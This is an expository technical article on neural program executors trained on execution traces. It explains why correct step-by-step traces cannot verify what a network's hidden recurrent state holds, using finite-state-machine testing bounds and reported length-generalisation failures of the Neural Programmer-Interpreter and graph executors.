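# Hidden recurrent state in neural program executors trained on execution traces

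## Neural program executors and training on execution traces

A neural program executor is a neural network that carries out an algorithm by producing its steps one after another. To add two numbers, for example, it emits the operations of written addition, such as writing a digit, carrying a one and moving a column to the left, rather than outputting the sum at once. Researchers usually train such networks on execution traces, which are recordings of the steps that an ordinary, correct program takes on particular inputs. Training a network to reproduce those steps is called trace supervision.

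A network that emits every step correctly may still not have learned the program. Most executors also pass a vector of numbers, called the recurrent state, from each step to the next. This state helps determine every later step, but it does not appear in the trace, so comparing the emitted steps with the recorded ones does not examine it.

A network can reproduce every step of its training traces and still fail on other inputs. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, trained networks on breadth-first search, which explores a graph outward from a start node, one layer of neighbours at a time. At each step the network had to mark the nodes reached so far. Six of the 23 models in their main training run reproduced every mark on all 6,000 training graphs but failed on graphs that were both dense and much deeper. After a stretch of exact steps, they marked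 nodes as reached before the search had got there. The other 17 models solved the same deep graphs perfectly, although they differed from the six only in the random seed that set their initial weights and the order of the examples.

Kant (2018), in *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis*, distinguishes program synthesis, in which a system returns a human-readable program, from program induction, in which it only mimics a program. Executors fall under induction. Training them produces weights rather than a readable program, so any claim about which program the network has learned must rest on its behaviour or on an examination of its internals.

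### Recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network applies the same weights at every step of a sequence. At step $t$, it combines the current input $x_t$ with the previous vector $h_{t-1}$ to compute a new vector, $h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$, and then computes its output from $h_t$. Earlier inputs can affect later outputs only through $h$, unless they changed something outside the network that affects later inputs.

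The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network built to hold information over many steps. It keeps a second vector, the cell, alongside the hidden vector. Learned gates, which are multipliers between 0 and 1, control how much of the old cell to keep, how much new content to add and how much of the result to pass to the rest of the network. Any meaning these numbers have comes from training rather than from the architecture.

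### The Neural Programmer-Interpreter

*Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (Reed and de Freitas, 2015) describes the NPI, a program executor built around an LSTM that calls named subprograms and acts on an external environment. For addition, the environment is a scratch pad, a grid with one row for each of the two input numbers, one for the carries and one for the output. Each row has a pointer that can move left or right.

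One step of the NPI begins with an encoder, which is specific to the kind of environment:

$$s_t = f_{enc}(e_t, a_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is the observation, the part of the environment that the network receives at step $t$. In addition it consists of the four values under the four pointers, without the rest of the pad and without the pointers' positions. The arguments $a_t$ are three integers passed on by the calling program. The encoder turns both into a vector $s_t$ of fixed length. The LSTM core then combines $s_t$ with $p_t$, a learned vector that identifies the running program, and with the recurrent state from the previous step:

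$$h_t = f_{lstm}(s_t, p_t, h_{t-1})$$

Three decoders take $h_t$ as their only input, so every output of the network is computed from the recurrent state. The first, $r_t = f_{end}(h_t)$, gives the probability that the current program should return. The second, $k_t = f_{prog}(h_t)$, gives a key, which the NPI compares with the keys in a program memory, a table with one row per program. The best match is the next program to call. The third, $a_{t+1} = f_{arg}(h_t)$, gives the arguments for that call. In the experiments, the core had two layers of 256 units, each with a hidden and a cell value, so it carried 1,024 numbers from step to step.

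Each call starts with $h$ set to zero and runs the core in a loop. At each step, the core selects a subprogram. The interpreter then pushes the caller's hidden units and program vector onto a stack and starts the subprogram with a fresh $h$ of zeros. The hierarchy has a single lowest-level program, ACT, which moves a pointer or writes a value and calls no other program. When $r$ passes a threshold of 0.5, the call ends, and the interpreter pops the caller's hidden units off the stack and resumes the caller where it stopped.

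A call frame is the period from the start of a call to its return, together with that call's recurrent state. The program vector and the arguments stay fixed throughout a call frame, so only the observation and $h$ can change from one step to the next. A subprogram's $h$ is discarded when it returns, so the caller gets information about the subprogram's work only through the environment. Cai, Shin and Song (2017) stress this reset of $h$ in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* because it makes recursive programs possible in the same architecture.

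### The trace of 96 + 125

Reed and de Freitas print the trace that their trained model generated for 96 + 125. The run starts with a call to ADD and all four pointers on the rightmost column. ADD calls the subprograms ADD1, which adds the digits of one column, and LSHIFT, which moves the pointers to the next column, in turn.

| Call made by ADD | Steps inside the call | Scratch pad afterwards |
|---|---|---|
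| ADD1 (6 + 5) | Write 1 in the output row; call CARRY, which moves the carry pointer left, writes 1 and moves the pointer back | Output 1, carry of 1 above the tens |
| LSHIFT | Move the four pointers left, one after another | Pointers on the tens |
| ADD1 (9 + 2 + 1) | Write 2 in the output row; call CARRY, with the same three actions | Output 21, carry of 1 above the hundreds |
| LSHIFT | The same four moves | Pointers on the hundreds |
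| ADD1 (1 + 1) | Write 2 in the output row | Output 221 |
| LSHIFT | The same four moves | Pointers beyond the last digit |

Including ADD itself, the trace has 30 lines, of which nine are calls to named programs and 21 are elementary actions. Each line is an emitted step that an observer can compare with the reference program. The observer can also see the arguments, how the calls are nested, where they return and what the pad contains. If the model writes a wrong digit or omits a carry, the first bad line is easy to find. The record does not include the thousand or so numbers in $h$.

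The first call to CARRY shows why the network needs $h$. When CARRY starts, the pointers are on the 6, the 5, an untouched carry cell and the 1 just written. The correct first step is to move the carry pointer left, onto another untouched carry cell that holds the same value. The other three pointers, the program and its arguments stay the same. The core therefore receives the same input as before, but the correct next step is now to write a 1, so the network can only distinguish the two situations through $h$.

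Reed and de Freitas note that in many problems the current observation does not contain enough information to determine the next action, and that the LSTM's hidden units can supply what is missing. In this call, the recurrent state has to record only that the pointer has already moved, but it could hold far more without changing the printed trace.

### The training objective

For each step the training data contain an input, made up of the observation, the current program and its arguments, and a target output, made up of the next program, the next arguments and whether to return. Reed and de Freitas write the input as $\xi_t^{inp}$ and the target as $\xi_t^{out}$, and adjust the weights to maximise the log-probability of the correct outputs, summed over the trace:

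$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(\xi_t^{out} \mid \xi_1^{inp}, \ldots, \xi_t^{inp})$$

Each term of the sum splits into three:

$$\log P(i_{t+1} \mid h_t) + \log P(a_{t+1} \mid h_t) + \log P(r_t \mid h_t)$$

where $i_{t+1}$ is the identifier of the next program. The state $h_t$ stands to the right of the bar every time. It is what the predictions depend on, and no term compares it with a correct value. There could hardly be such a term, since the reference program has no vector of this kind to record.

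During training, the gradient flows back through the recurrent state $h$ and shapes it, sometimes heavily, but only as far as $h$ affects the emitted steps. Two networks that give the same probabilities to the correct steps have the same score, even if their recurrent states differ. A perfect score means that the network's outputs agree with the program on the recorded inputs. The objective does not measure how the network will continue from states that no training run produced.

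### Graph executors and hints

Graph executors do not use named subprograms. Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, trained graph neural networks to imitate the individual steps of breadth-first search, the Bellman-Ford algorithm for shortest paths and Prim's algorithm for minimum spanning trees. A graph neural network keeps a vector for every node, and at each step every node combines the messages from its neighbours into a new vector. An encoder turns the problem and the algorithm's current state into vectors, a processor (the graph network proper) performs one step of computation, and a decoder turns the result into a prediction of the algorithm's next state. Bohde, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, write the processor's input for node $i$ as $[\bar{x}_i^{(t)}, h_i^{(t-1)}]$, where $\bar{x}_i^{(t)}$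 is the node's encoded current features and $h_i^{(t-1)}$ is its processed vector from the previous step. These processed vectors are the recurrent state, which is spread over the graph. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026) describes this design as the standard framework in most earlier work.

The usual benchmark is CLRS-30, introduced in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022). It contains 30 algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*, covering sorting, searching, dynamic programming, graph problems, string matching and geometry. For each run it supplies the input, the final output and a series of hints, which are intermediate states of the algorithm used as training targets. When insertion sort works on the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1, the hints encode the partly sorted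 lists, first 2, 5, 4, 3, 1, then 2, 4, 5, 3, 1 and so on, along with markers for the current position and the place of insertion. The hints are coarser than the textbook's pseudocode. They omit insertion sort's backward scan for the right slot because a graph network can examine all positions at once. A later version, *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024), presents the traces as text for language models.

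Like the NPI's loss, this loss has no target for the hidden state, which here consists of the node vectors that the processor carries forward. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) gives the loss in its common form, the error on the final output plus the errors on the hints at every step. The benchmark's designers included the node vectors to give the model long-range capacity. They warned in a footnote that networks trained on hints usually fail to reproduce the hints perfectly and deviate from the target algorithm in subtle ways.

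### Teacher forcing and distribution shift

In teacher forcing, the researcher feeds the network the correct next step, which is always available during training, in place of the network's own prediction. During training, the NPI receives the identifier of the correct next program, but at test time it has to find the program using a key it produces itself. The CLRS-30 baselines received the correct hints with probability 0.5 at each step, because otherwise the losses tended to grow without bound on algorithms with numerical hints.

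Teacher forcing stabilises training, but it also gets the network used to error-free inputs that it will not receive after training. Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, found other ways to stabilise the CLRS models and dropped teacher forcing. When they put it back, performance fell significantly on the sorting algorithms and on Kruskal's algorithm, though it improved on naive string matching.

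Teacher forcing affects the recurrent state less than one might expect, because the trace contains no correct value of $h$ to substitute. It can replace a wrong program call or hint with the right one, but it leaves errors in $h$, if "errors" is even the right word, uncorrected.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used in training and those that come later. For executors, the difference is mostly in problem size. Ibarz and colleagues count new problems of the training size as in-distribution and larger problems as out-of-distribution, and CLRS-30 specifies training on 16 nodes and testing on 64. In the first results, a message-passing network scored above 90% on nearly all tasks at the training size but averaged 45% on the larger test problems, where the best baseline reached 51%. Ibarz and colleagues raised the best average by more than 20 percentage points the same year,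 so the first results don't show the limits of the approach.

On a larger input, the run takes more steps, so the recurrent state is updated more times than in training. Perfect agreement with short traces does little to constrain how the state behaves over a much longer run. In the breadth-first search experiment, 99% of the training graphs were at most five hops deep, while the deepest of the dense test graphs reached 108. Nodes in a larger graph may also have more neighbours, and sums over neighbours may take values that never occurred in training.

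Cai and colleagues suspected that program interpreters likewise come to depend on incidental features of the training examples, such as input length, that have no place in the program. After training on problems of up to 20 digits, the NPI added correctly at every length Reed and de Freitas tried, up to 3,000 digits, but its bubble sort failed on arrays of far fewer than 3,000 elements. A network with an unconstrained recurrent state can evidently generalise very well, but it is not guaranteed to do so.

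### Why researchers adopted traces

The alternative is to train on inputs and final answers alone, but early attempts to teach algorithms that way went poorly. *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) cites the Neural Turing Machine, a network that had to learn on its own how to read and write an external memory. Step-by-step supervision leaves a network much less to work out unaided.

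Training on execution traces also reduces the number of examples needed. On arrays of length 20, the NPI learned to sort almost perfectly from eight example traces, whereas an LSTM of the same size that mapped input sequences directly to output sequences needed more than 250 examples. The comparison somewhat favours the NPI, since a single bubble-sort trace contains many labelled steps and the NPI trains on the subprogram calls within it. Reed and de Freitas acknowledge this and say they wanted few examples with rich labels. The NPI can also save memory by training on each subprogram separately. A full bubble-sort trace grows with the square of the array's length, but the subprogram traces grow only in proportion to the length.

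Learned subprograms can be reused. Reed and de Freitas took a network trained on addition, sorting and rotating images of cars, froze its core, and added a program to find the largest element of an array. The new program calls the existing bubble sort, then a second new routine that moves the pointers to the right-hand end. They trained only the two new program vectors. The network found the maximum in every test case and lost no accuracy on the older tasks.

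The evidence that training on intermediate steps helps graph executors is mixed. In the 2019 experiments by Veličković and colleagues, the best network trained on the steps of both breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford predicted 88.8% of the final shortest-path pointers correctly on graphs of 100 nodes, compared with 78.8% for a network trained without intermediate steps. A network trained on the steps of Bellman-Ford alone reached only 81.1%, and on graphs of 20 nodes, the training size, it did much worse than the network trained without steps (78.3% against 95.6%). Most of the benefit seems to have come from learning two related algorithms together, which the shared steps made possible.

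The remaining reason is that steps can be checked. All correct sorting algorithms produce the same output from the same input, so final answers cannot show which of them a network has learned, or whether it has learned any. Comparing the model's hints with the reference trace can at least show a mismatch. Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained the standard CLRS model on insertion sort and found that the error on the final output fell quickly while the error on the hints barely moved. By the fourth step, the model's internal vectors already decoded to a fully sorted list for half of the 64 test sequences, although no reference run finished before step 14. The model was sorting by some method other than insertion sort, and comparing it with the trace was enough to detect the problem. However, the six breadth-first search models pass that comparison on every training graph, and their fault was found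 only on kinds of graphs that were absent from training.

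## What the recurrent state can hold and why a correct trace does not reveal it

An NPI can pass information from one step to a later one in two ways. It can change the environment, by writing a digit or moving a pointer, so that a later observation differs, or it can change the recurrent state $h$. Every write and pointer move appears as a step in the trace, so a reader can follow the information that passes through the environment, but the trace has no separate record of what passes through $h$. How much information can pass through $h$ depends first on how long one $h$ lasts.

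### How long one recurrent state lasts

In the NPI, a recurrent state lasts for one call frame. Some call frames are always short, while others grow with the input.

Bubble sort has both kinds. It sweeps through an array from left to right, compares each pair of neighbours and swaps them if they are in the wrong order, then starts again from the left. Reed and de Freitas split it into four programs. BUBBLESORT is the main program, BUBBLE performs one sweep, BSTEP makes one comparison and moves to the next pair, and RESET returns the pointers to the start. The lengths below follow from the traces they print for sorting and addition.

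| Program | Steps in one call frame | With 20 elements or digits |
|---|---|---|
| BUBBLESORT | BUBBLE and RESET, once per element | 40 |
| BUBBLE | One pointer move, then one BSTEP per pair of neighbours | 20 |
| RESET | One LSHIFT per pair of neighbours, then one pointer move | 20 |
| BSTEP | Compare and perhaps swap, then move right | 2 |
| ADD | ADD1 and LSHIFT, once per column | About 40 |
| CARRY | Move left, write 1, move right | 3 |

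The longest training inputs for both tasks had length 20. A call to BSTEP or CARRY takes no more steps on a long input than on a short one, so its recurrent state never has to last longer than it did in training. The state of BUBBLE, however, has to last for 60 steps on an array of 60 elements. The state of ADD has to last for about 6,000 steps in a sum of 3,000-digit numbers, 150 times as many as in training, and ADD still worked at that length.

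The stack also preserves a caller's state through the many actions of the programs that caller invokes. Sorting 20 elements takes more than 1,500 elementary actions, but the state of BUBBLESORT changes only 40 times.

Splitting a task into subprograms limits what any one hidden state can accumulate. Reed and de Freitas also consider a flat NPI, without subprograms, which would run the whole sort in a single call frame. It could count the elements during its first sweep and use the count to time every later sweep. The NPI with subprograms can't do this, because each sweep is a new call to BUBBLE and starts with $h$ set to zero. A count from one sweep could reach the next only through the environment or the arguments, and the trace records both.

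Graph executors have no call frames. In Bohde and colleagues' equations, the node vectors start at zero and the processor passes them on at every step until the run ends, so anything that enters them early can still influence the final answer.

### What the state can contain

Some programs cannot run correctly without a recurrent state. CARRY, for example, has to act differently on two identical inputs. Reed and de Freitas write that a network that sorts arrays of different lengths must have some information about the array's length and the number of steps taken so far.

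The environment supplies the information needed to decide when to stop. A third pointer counts the sweeps by moving one place to the right after each one, and an extra bit marks whether a pointer is at the start or the end of the array. A correct BUBBLESORT can therefore stop when the third pointer reaches the end, and a correct BUBBLE can stop when its own pointer does, so neither has to count anything in $h$.

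The network could count steps in $h$. The vector changes at every step, and if some part of it changes regularly, the network has a step count that can affect any later decision in the same call. The network can also use $h$ to keep its place in a memorised sequence. This is the right solution for CARRY, whose three actions never vary. For ADD, memorising twenty alternations between ADD1 and LSHIFT would be wrong, but on 20-digit numbers a network that did so would make the same calls as one that detected the last digit.

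An NPI can hold the length of the input only after counting up to it, because neither the values under the pointers nor the end bit reveals the length at the start of a call. In a graph executor where every node sums messages from all the others, $h$ can hold the number of nodes as early as the first exchange.

None of this takes much room. A count up to 40 fits into six binary digits, and the NPI's core carries 1,024 numbers.

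Whether the correct rule needs $h$ depends on what the designers let the network observe. The original addition environment encoded each cell with ten values, one for each digit. Cai and colleagues found that their version needed an eleventh, marking the end of the input, to terminate properly. Without a visible end, an executor must rely on something else to stop, and a step count in $h$ is an obvious candidate.

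Bohde and colleagues argue that, for the graph algorithms in CLRS-30, the hints at each step contain the algorithm's entire state. If so, the current hints determine the next ones regardless of earlier steps, which is called the Markov property. A correct executor needs no information from earlier steps when this property holds, but it needs $h$ when the property fails, as in CARRY.

A network can also learn to use a necessary state in a way that still works on much longer inputs. As a comparison for addition, Reed and de Freitas trained a plain LSTM that read both numbers from the last digit backwards and output each digit of the sum as it went. It had no scratch pad, so it had to remember the carry in its recurrent state. With twice as many training examples as the NPI and no traces of subprogram calls, it generalised to sums of a little over 2,000 digits. The concern is therefore recurrent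 content that changes a step only on inputs absent from training, not reliance on recurrent state in itself.

### How the state affects the result

In the NPI, $h$ can spoil a result only by causing a wrong step. Reed and de Freitas write the change in the environment as

$$e_{t+1} \sim f_{env}(e_t, p_t, a_t)$$

so the next environment depends on the current one, the program and its arguments. The recurrent state is not in the formula. Suppose that on some input the network emits exactly the steps of the reference program. Both start from the same scratch pad. If the two pads are the same before a step and the step is the same, they are the same after it, and so on to the end of the run. A correct trace therefore guarantees a correct sum or a sorted array on that input, whatever $h$ contained. The content of $h$ matters for what the network will do on other inputs.

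Graph executors lack this guarantee. In the design that Bohde and colleagues describe, a linear decoder computes the next hints from the node vectors at every step, and also the final output at the last step. No component executes the hints as the scratch pad executes a write. The predicted hints re-enter the network through the encoder, but the node vectors also pass directly to the next step, so information can reach the answer by either path. A graph executor can therefore predict every hint correctly and still give a wrong output, or reach the right output by a different method from the one its hints describe. The insertion-sort model that Mylonas and Spyropoulos examined is an example of the second case, because its vectors decoded to a sorted list long before the reference run had finished.

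Checking a graph executor's run therefore requires comparing the output as well as the hints. Even when both match, the comparison covers only that input, as with the NPI.

### Two rules with the same traces

A small invented example shows how two executors can agree on every training trace but behave differently on other inputs. The example uses a simplified BUBBLE that has already made its opening pointer move. At each step it observes only whether its right-hand pointer is still inside the array, and it either calls BSTEP or returns. The rest of the sorting program works correctly.

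Rule A calls BSTEP while the pointer is inside the array and returns at the end marker. Rule B does the same, except that it also returns after six calls. Rule A needs no memory, but Rule B needs a count of its calls, which a network would have to keep in $h$.

| Array length | BSTEP calls per sweep, rule A | BSTEP calls per sweep, rule B | Chance that rule B sorts distinct values in random order |
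|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | Certain |
| 7 | 6 | 6 | Certain |
| 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 in 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 in 72 |
| 10 | 9 | 6 | 1 in 720 |

Up to length 7, the end marker appears by the sixth call, so the limit in rule B has no effect and the two rules emit the same traces. At length 8, every sweep under rule B stops one comparison early. Rule B sorts the first seven elements but never compares the last one, so the array ends up sorted only if the largest value was already last. This happens one time in eight when the values are distinct and in random order, and about 18% of the time with random single digits, where ties are possible.

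On an array of length 8, comparing traces exposes rule B every time, because the seventh BSTEP is missing. Comparing final answers misses the fault in the one case in eight where the array comes out sorted. Comparing traces is therefore a more sensitive test than comparing answers, but only on inputs where the rules differ.

If the training arrays have at most seven elements, though, the training objective cannot distinguish the two rules. The limit of six calls in the example is arbitrary, and a limit of seven, fifty or a million would fit the same traces equally well. In the actual sorting experiment, which trained on arrays of 2 to 20 elements, any limit of 19 calls or more would have fit the traces.

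### The argument in terms of finite-state machines

The example is one case of a general result about finite-state machines. Such a machine has a finite set of states, including a start state. For each state $q$ and input $x$, a function $\delta(q, x)$ gives the next state and a function $\lambda(q, x)$ gives the output. Within one call frame, a trained NPI core running on a digital computer is such a machine. Its state is $h$, its input is the observation, the program and the program's arguments, and its output is the next call or the return. Two machines are equivalent if they give the same outputs for every input sequence of any length, but comparing traces covers only finitely many sequences.

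Moore (1956), in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, studied what an experimenter can learn about a sequential machine from its inputs and outputs alone. One of his theorems, as Fields (2012) describes it in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, is that for any machine and any experiment on it, other machines would have given the same outcome, although some further experiment would distinguish them from the original. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, explain that if the longest test has $N$ inputs, a faulty machine can match the specification for $N$ inputs and differ from then on.

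An experimenter can conclude much more from a machine's outputs by knowing how many states it can have. If two machines with $n$ and $m$ states give the same outputs for every input sequence of length $n + m - 1$, they are equivalent.

To prove this, we pool the $n + m$ states of both machines and group them separately for each length $k = 1, 2, \ldots$, putting two states in the same group if they produce the same outputs on every sequence of $k$ inputs. If all the states are in one group for length 1, no input sequence ever reveals a difference, so the machines are equivalent. Otherwise there are at least two groups.

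Each increase in $k$ either splits some group or leaves them all unchanged. Once an increase splits nothing, no later one will. Suppose the increase from $k$ to $k + 1$ splits nothing, but some sequence separates two states for the first time at length $k + 2$. After its first input, the remaining $k + 1$ inputs separate the states' successors. Those successors must already differ at length $k$, because the increase to $k + 1$ split nothing. The original two states would then have differed at length $k + 1$, which is a contradiction. There are at most $n + m$ groups, and the count starts at two or more, so the splitting must end by length $n + m - 1$. If the two start states are still in the same group at that length, no longer sequence will separate them.

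Vaandrager and Melse trace the idea of tests that are complete for machines of limited size back to Moore and to Hennie's 1964 work. Textbook versions often use automata that only accept or reject a sequence, for which the bound is one lower. *Remarks on separating words* (2011) gives this bound as $m + n - 2$ and notes that it cannot be reduced. *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) proves it by the same method of joining the two automata and refining the groups. The bound is lower because these automata already accept or reject the empty sequence, while the machines considered here produce no output until the first input arrives.

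For the two sorting rules, the bound is exact. Rule A has one state and Rule B has seven, one for each number of calls made so far, from zero to six, so the formula gives $1 + 7 - 1 = 7$. Each observation is either inside the array or at the end, which makes 64 possible sequences of six observations, and the rules agree on all of them. They disagree on one of the 128 sequences of seven, the one in which every observation is inside the array.

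An array of seven elements does not produce that sequence, because it yields only six observations inside the array before the end marker. The shortest array that separates the rules therefore has eight elements. If a tester somehow knew that a network's version of this simplified BUBBLE had at most seven states, correct traces on arrays of every length up to eight would prove that version equivalent to rule A on arrays of any length.

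### Why the bound gives no practical test for an LSTM

The theorem requires a limit on the number of states, and the only limit we can set for an LSTM without examining its internals is too large to be useful. If a computer stores each of the 1,024 numbers in the NPI's core in 32 bits, the core could be in any of $2^{32{,}768}$ states, a number with almost 10,000 digits. Even if only the sign of each number mattered, there would be $2^{1024}$ states. In either case, the tests would have to include input sequences with about as many steps as there are possible states.

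Realistic observations add to the difficulty. In the sorting environment that Cai and colleagues used, the network receives two values, each with eleven possibilities, and one yes-or-no flag, so there are up to 242 possible observations and about $5 \times 10^{16}$ sequences of seven observations. Many of these sequences cannot occur in a real sort, but those that can may still outnumber the sequences in a training set of 1,216 arrays.

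A trained network may well use far fewer states than it could. It may have learned rule A, with the rest of $h$ varying in ways that never affect an output. Traces cannot establish this because, as Fields explains, finite observations put a lower limit on the number of states but no upper limit. The trace of CARRY shows that the network distinguishes at least two situations, but no trace can rule out that it distinguishes more.

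Engineers who test ordinary hardware and software from outside face the same problem. They usually assume that a faulty system has only a few more states than its specification. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) describes the number of extra states as a measure of the tester's uncertainty and attributes the exponential growth in the size of the tests to it. Vaandrager and Melse doubt that the assumption is realistic, because each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. An LSTM with a thousand real-valued units fits the assumption especially poorly, because each unit can take many more than two values.

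Another proposed assumption lets a tester allow for many more states. The tester starts with a set of input sequences that reach every state of the specification, and assumes that every state of the faulty system can be reached from the end of one of those sequences with at most $k$ more inputs. The number of states this permits grows exponentially with $k$, and some existing test methods cover all such systems.

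Rule B shows how a step count can go undetected even with this approach. Its specification, rule A, has a single state, and the state of rule B that causes the error lies six inputs from the start. A tester who chose $k = 3$ would have assumed that no fault lies that far away. Vaandrager and Melse mention that Moore used combination locks as an example of machines that defeat testing, since a lock opens only after one particular sequence. A step limit is much like a lock whose combination is a long run of ordinary inputs. It is easier to find than an arbitrary combination, because any sufficiently long array will trigger it, but the tester does not know what length is sufficient.

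### Whether traces prevent shortcuts

In his survey, Kant takes a more favourable view of trace supervision. He writes that networks trained only on inputs and outputs may find shortcuts in the space of programs, and that full execution traces prevent this because every function call in every stack frame is checked against a reference program. He regards this effect partly as a drawback, since it ties the network to a known algorithm. Elsewhere he counts it as an advantage that the NPI learns a specific sorting algorithm from its traces rather than an "intuitive" procedure.

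Kant is right about shortcuts that change the emitted steps. A network could sort single digits by counting how often each one occurs and writing them out in order, but the training objective would penalise it at every step that differed from bubble sort's comparisons and swaps. This constrains the NPI because the network can change the array only through the steps it emits. The constraint is weaker in graph executors, which can compute the answer in their node vectors before their hints show it.

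The claim fails for shortcuts in how the network chooses its steps. Rule B calls the same subprograms in the same order as rule A on every array in its training range, so checking every function call there cannot distinguish the two rules. Kant's survey later describes a similar case. He takes Cai and colleagues' experiments with recursive traces to confirm that the original NPI, which was trained on full execution traces, was probably overfitting to incidental features such as input length. This is compatible with his earlier claim only if the traces constrain what the network does on the recorded inputs but leave open what it relies on to do it.

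A defender of trace supervision could reply that rule B is contrived. Real training sets contain traces of many inputs, which might be enough to select the intended program if training also favours simple rules.

Training on more varied lengths helps because each additional length rules out another possible limit on the number of calls. Training on lengths up to 20, for example, rules out every limit below 19. A larger range leaves fewer wrong rules that could matter in practice, and if users will never sort more than a thousand elements, traces of that length deal with this particular fault. But infinitely many rules still fit the traces, and inputs can differ in more than length. In Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi's breadth-first search experiment, the faulty networks failed on graphs that were both dense and deep. Cai and colleagues consider it impractical to collect enough examples to separate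 all the possible programs. They add that a network trained on gradually longer inputs may still learn a spurious, overly complex version of the program, even though the program itself stays short.

Whether a network learns rule A therefore depends mostly on how strongly training favors simple rules. Rule A has fewer states than rule B or any other rule with a limit, so the worry would disappear if training always found the rule with the fewest states. The successful cases, such as the NPI's addition program and most of the breadth-first search networks, suggest that training often finds something close to that rule. But the six faulty search networks differed from the successful ones only in their random seeds, so any preference for simplicity was unreliable.

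Training also may not minimise the number of states, because an LSTM has no list of states to shorten. It computes $h_t$ from $h_{t-1}$ at every step, and it follows rule A only if whether it returns is independent of everything in $h_{t-1}$. The training objective has no term that rewards complete independence, and a slight dependence adds very little to the loss. Suppose, again as an illustration, that while the pointer of BUBBLE is inside the array, the log-odds of returning at step $t$ are $-10 + 0.2t$. At step 20, the longest in training, the probability of returning too early is about 0.25%, so the loss is tiny and the emitted steps are all correct. At step 50 the probability reaches one half, which is the threshold for ending the call. This network would correctly sort arrays more than twice as long as those in training, but would cut its sweeps short on still longer ones.

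Fields argues that, given Moore's theorem, we cannot conclude that a system has only the states that observations have revealed. We can still, he says, adopt the simplest model as a hypothesis and test it further, as scientists routinely do. The hypothesis that a neural executor has learned rule A may be a good one, especially after the executor has succeeded on inputs much longer than its training data. But it is still a prediction about untested inputs, and a failure on a longer array could refute it. Reed and de Freitas saw sweeps with the wrong number of steps on long arrays. A slowly drifting count would produce that kind of error, although the traces alone cannot show whether one was the cause.

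## Program interpreters that fail on longer inputs

The paper that introduced the NPI architecture was also the first to report an NPI failing on longer inputs. Reed and de Freitas trained the network to bubble-sort arrays of single digits, with 64 example traces for each length from 2 to 20, or 1,216 in all. It could sort arrays of up to about 60 elements, three times the longest in training. From length 60 onwards, the pointers took the wrong number of steps as they moved across the array. Reed and de Freitas wrote that this suggested a limit related to counting.

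The result was better than that of the LSTM that mapped unsorted arrays directly to sorted ones. That LSTM learned from the same 1,216 examples and failed on arrays longer than 25 elements.

On 60 elements, BUBBLE should call BSTEP 59 times, and RESET should call LSHIFT 59 times. A sweep of the wrong length means one of these loops stopped too early or too late, even though the environment marks the ends of the array. The network may not have received that mark clearly. Reed and de Freitas's formula for the sorting encoder has no separate term for the start-and-end bit, so the bit is presumably part of the encoded array values. If it did not reach the network at every step, the network would have had to do some counting.

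### Bubble sort with small training sets

Cai and colleagues wrote their own implementation of the NPI, since no public one existed, and trained it on far less data. Their training set for bubble sort had 100 traces from arrays of at most two elements. They used the same arrays to train three versions of the program. The non-recursive version loops, as in the original. In the fully recursive version, each loop becomes a program that calls itself, so every pass starts with $h$ at zero. The partially recursive version does this only for the main program, BUBBLESORT, and leaves the loops inside BUBBLE and RESET unchanged. They tested each version on 30 random arrays of each length.

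| Array length | Non-recursive | Partially recursive | Fully recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 23% | 100% |
| 4 | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| 8, 20 and 90 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

About 22% of arrays of three random digits are already sorted, as are about 7% of arrays of four. A program that stopped immediately, without changing the array, would have matched the partially recursive version at length 3 and come close to both failing versions at length 4. The low scores at these lengths are therefore no evidence of partial success, and the partially recursive version's small lead over the non-recursive one means little.

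The collapse at length 3 isn't surprising, because no sweep in the training set contained more than one comparison. The rule "compare once, then return" fits all 100 traces as well as the correct rule does. With one comparison per sweep, an array of three random digits ends up sorted whenever the last digit is at least as large as the other two, which happens 38.5% of the time. The non-recursive version sorted only two of 30 arrays, so it must have made other errors too, perhaps including runs that never ended properly, but Cai and colleagues report only the accuracies.

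The fully recursive version learned from the same arrays, with the same kind of encoder, and sorted every test array up to length 90. The non-recursive version therefore did not fail because the training set had too few examples of digits to compare.

### A second bubble sort, with the ends of the array in view

Cai and colleagues also trained a network on a variant of bubble sort with simpler observations. The network received the answers to four yes-or-no questions instead of the two digits under the pointers. The questions were whether the left value was no larger than the right one, whether each of the two sweeping pointers was inside the array, and whether the sweep counter had reached the array's length. These answers cover everything a correct program needs to decide when to stop. The training set had three traces, two from arrays of length 7 and one from an array of length 6.

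| Array length | Non-recursive | Recursive |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 90% | 100% |
| 7 | 86.7% | 100% |
| 8 | 6.7% | 100% |
| 9, 10, 12, 15 and 70 | 0% | 100% |

The network processed 26 of 30 arrays correctly at length 7, but only two of 30 at length 8. Cai and colleagues attribute the drop to the training set, whose longest arrays had seven elements. The network could see at every step whether its pointers were still inside the array, so a lack of information did not cause the failure.

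If the scores count correctly sorted arrays, the size of the drop also suggests that the error was in the loops within each sweep. A main program that stopped after seven sweeps would still sort every array of length 8, because eight elements never need more than seven sweeps. At length 9 it would fail only when the smallest value was last, which happens one time in nine if the values are distinct. A limit of six comparisons per sweep, as in the invented rule B, would sort one array in eight at length 8 and one in 72 at length 9, which is consistent with the observed scores of two and zero out of 30.

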